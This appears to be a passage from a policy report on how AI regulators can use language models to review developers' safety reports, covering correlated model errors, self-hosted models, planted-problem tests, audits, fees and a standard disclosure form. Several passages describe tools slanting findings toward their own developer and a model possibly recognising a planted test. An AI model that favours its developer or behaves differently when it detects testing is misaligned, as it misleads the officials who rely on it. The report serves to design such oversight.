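*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

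Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation was 0.56. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

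n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4. A regulator that asked all three and got the same answer would therefore have much less confirmation than it seemed.

The choice of models matters more than the number. A frontier model and a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had an average correlation of only 0.07. The chance that two models both miss a defect is

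pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the chances that each misses it. Two frontier models that each miss one defect in ten would both miss it 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but 6 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.56. If the second model were an open-weight one that missed twice as many defects, with a correlation of 0.07, both would miss only 2.8 percent. A weaker model can therefore be the better second reader. The correlations come from judging short answers, so they might be different for safety reports.

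Taking a majority vote among several AI models loses much of the benefit of consulting more than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer, which could outvote the right one. A regulator should therefore ask several models to list possible problems and have an official check every problem that any of them lists.

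Some errors would remain with any number of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5 percent of problems in a mathematics benchmark, though that was only 17 problems. In an example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy of a reaction per mole, following a common convention, when the expected answer was per gram. Similarly, if every model had learned from the industry's documents that a four-day test counts as a proper evaluation, they might all fail to mention that the test was short.

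People's errors seem to vary more than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In a serious case, a second official is probably a better check than a second model.

However, these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and comparing models exposes favouritism towards a developer more easily. If each model favoured its own developer, Claude and GPT should disagree about Anthropic and OpenAI. If comparing a second model's output took two hours per case, the unit would finish about 30 fewer cases a year.

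### Models on the regulator's own computers

A regulator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not depend on the supplier for access. No company sees its queries, and no foreign government can switch the model off remotely. The model also stays the same until the regulator replaces it, so bias test results remain valid.

Running a model privately does not remove slants it acquired in training. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but those models showed the second-highest partiality when Finke and Casper tested models from seven companies. Many open-weight models also come from companies that an AI regulator oversees, so company separation would still apply.

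Open-weight models are often less accurate. In the Colombian test, they averaged 71.6 percent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 80.4 percent for proprietary models. But the best of them, GLM 5.2, scored 85.6 percent, statistically level with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Good prompts can also narrow the gap. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models could approach frontier models at checking proofs when researchers gave them several prompts, each for a narrow part of the check. Assessing a safety report is less clearly defined than checking a proof, but a regulator could divide some of the work in the same way.

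If the weaker model doubled the checking time in the 90-hour case from 6 hours to 12, and two of the 36 officials had to maintain the system, the other 34 would finish about 770 cases a year. That is fewer than the 900 with a frontier model but well above the 600 without AI. The regulator would also have to pay for computers. A service shared across the Commission would spread the maintenance work and the computing bill. A regulator could also use its own model only for investigations and a commercial one for translation and other routine work.

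### Testing a tool with planted problems

A regulator can measure what its tool misses by planting known problems in old case files. Staff might move a failed test into an appendix, or state in one sentence that outside evaluators had only four days. They would ask the tool for a summary and count how many planted problems it reported. They could also run each file again with another company's name to see whether the tool reported fewer problems when the file named its own developer.

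Finding a large slant takes fairly little staff time. If a tool reports 90 percent of problems for other companies but only 80 percent for its developer, a test with about 200 planted problems under each name would detect the difference four times in five. Staff can use the same 200 problems for both names. At an hour each, this takes 200 hours, less than half a percent of the unit's working time. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent would take almost 700 problems under each name. Most slants measured so far are small, so a tool may still be slanted even if a modest test finds nothing.

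Officials should count the results themselves rather than leave it to a model, because Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Staff should repeat the test for every new version of the tool and keep the test files secret so that no developer can train a model on them.

The test finds only the kinds of problem that staff thought to plant. A model might also recognise a test, or identify the real company from technical details even after staff have changed the name. Staff could also plant problems in a few live summaries to check whether officials catch what the tool misses, but a supervisor would have to remove the planted problems before anyone made a decision.

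### Hiring staff and charging developers

More staff would reduce a regulator's need for AI and give it more people who can judge the AI's output. The illustrative unit would need 54 officials instead of 36 to finish 900 cases by hand. If each new official cost €150,000 a year, the 18 extra posts would cost €2.7 million a year. Even at twice that cost, they would take up only about 12 percent of the AI Office's €46.5 million.

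Money is a smaller obstacle to hiring technical staff than rigid pay scales and slow recruitment. Vaintrob recommends higher salaries for technical staff, faster hiring and security clearance, and better career prospects. Higher pay could also make officials less eager to please companies that might later employ them. But new staff need time to train, and hiring alone cannot keep up if the number of models grows several times over.

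In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give a rough first estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They recommend funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under its Digital Services Act. The €2.7 million would be €90,000 each if divided among 30 AI companies.

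Fees could create another kind of dependence if a few large developers paid most of a regulator's budget. To limit this, the law should set the fee and direct it into a common fund, so that companies cannot bargain over it during an investigation. Public money should cover enough of the budget that the regulator could restrict a major contributor without having to lay off staff.

### Required outside audits

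Governments can also make developers pay for part of the checking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an independent audit every year from 2028 for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

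In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the documents that developers must publish, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, so officials might never see the most sensitive findings.

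California has regulated AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of them by 2029, funded by registration fees. Only registered auditors may then conduct the audits that the law covers, and the state can remove those who break its rules. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law mentions no such ban.

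Auditors face the same question about using AI as regulators. They have long documents to read, and an auditor paid a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing sooner. The Illinois audit rules do not specify whether an auditor may use AI, or whether it may use the model of the company it is auditing. The ban on financial interests might not cover an ordinary software subscription. An official who avoids using a company's model could therefore still rely on an audit written partly with that model.

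Auditors may also be less independent than officials, because they need the company to hire them again. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that private audits are poor when auditors share the interests of the companies they audit. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, and found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm was severe, the risks uncertain and the information sensitive. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave much of the work on governance and security to private auditors. They did not measure which systems prevent the most harm.

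A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor itself and paying from the fee fund. It should also apply company separation to auditors, require a log of their AI use and repeat some of their work. With these safeguards, audits would still save time, but less than they first appear to.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set required outcomes, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to develop their own AI tools, and think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools.

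When Hadfield and Clark published the proposal, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Clark worked at Anthropic. Both companies stood to be regulated under such a system. This is a reason to ask who would benefit from the proposal, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The proposal could add much more expertise than public pay scales allow. It would also move the question of AI use to companies that compete for the developers' business. A private regulator that found fewer problems might attract more clients, and the government would have to notice from the outcomes that the regulator's standards were slipping.

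A government can judge regulators by outcomes when problems are frequent, as with fraudulent payments, but not when they are rare disasters. Suppose that good supervision keeps each developer's chance of a disaster at 1 percent a year and lax supervision doubles it. A good regulator with ten clients would have a 61 percent chance of a clean record after five years, and a lax one would still have a 36 percent chance. The government would need its own experts to tell them apart, so it could not use the market to avoid building capacity. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every circumstance.

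### Making delay costly for the company

The law could make a slow case bad for the company by placing the burden of proof on it. After a serious incident, for example, the company might have to restrict the affected feature until it showed it had fixed the fault.

Like a suspension during an investigation, this would protect users and remove the company's reason to delay. But it would also make the regulator's delays more harmful to honest companies and their customers. Companies would press the regulator to decide faster, which could lead it to rely more on AI. The harm would be smaller if the regulator had a deadline for its decision, starting only when the company's evidence is complete, and smaller still if the rule applied only to serious incidents.

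A milder version would require every developer to submit a standard form with its safety report. The form would ask how many days outside evaluators had, which tests the model failed and which tests the company stopped early, with a page reference for each answer. If the company left something out, the official would see a blank field, and could check an AI summary against the form in minutes. This would make omissions, the hardest errors to find, much easier to catch, and the company would do most of the extra work.

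A company could still lie on the form or answer vaguely, so false answers need a penalty and unanswered questions should count against the company. The form also can't cover a danger nobody has foreseen, and officials would still have to read the original reports in serious cases.

### Costs and benefits compared

For a regulator with little money, the best starting point is company separation, a use log, planted problems and a standard form. In the illustrative unit, the first three would take 965 hours a year, about two thirds of one official's time. The figures in the table use the same assumptions. Reserving the grave cases takes more staff time, but it protects against slants that every model shares.

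| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved grave cases | Slants of any origin; loss of staff expertise | 3,600 hours a year |
| Company separation | A model's favouritism towards its developer | 540 hours a year and a second tool |
| Use log | Not knowing which decisions a model influenced | 225 hours a year |
| Emergency waiver | Strict limits that collapse in a crisis | Weaker protection while it lasts |
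| Several companies' models | Errors and slants that the models do not share | About 1,800 hours a year |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Loss of access; exposure of queries | About 130 fewer cases a year, plus computers |
| Planted problems | Unmeasured errors and large slants | 200 hours for each version tested |
| More staff | Dependence on AI; shortage of expertise | €2.7 million a year for 18 officials |
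| Fees on developers | Shortage of public money | Some dependence on the industry's payments |
| Required outside audits | Shortage of staff and expertise | Fees for developers; staff time to check the auditors |
| Licensed private regulators | Shortage of public expertise | Public experts to supervise them; conflicts of interest |
| Burden of proof on the company | Harm to users while a case is pending | Losses for companies and users when a suspicion is wrong |
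| Standard form | Omissions in reports and summaries | Mostly the company's time |
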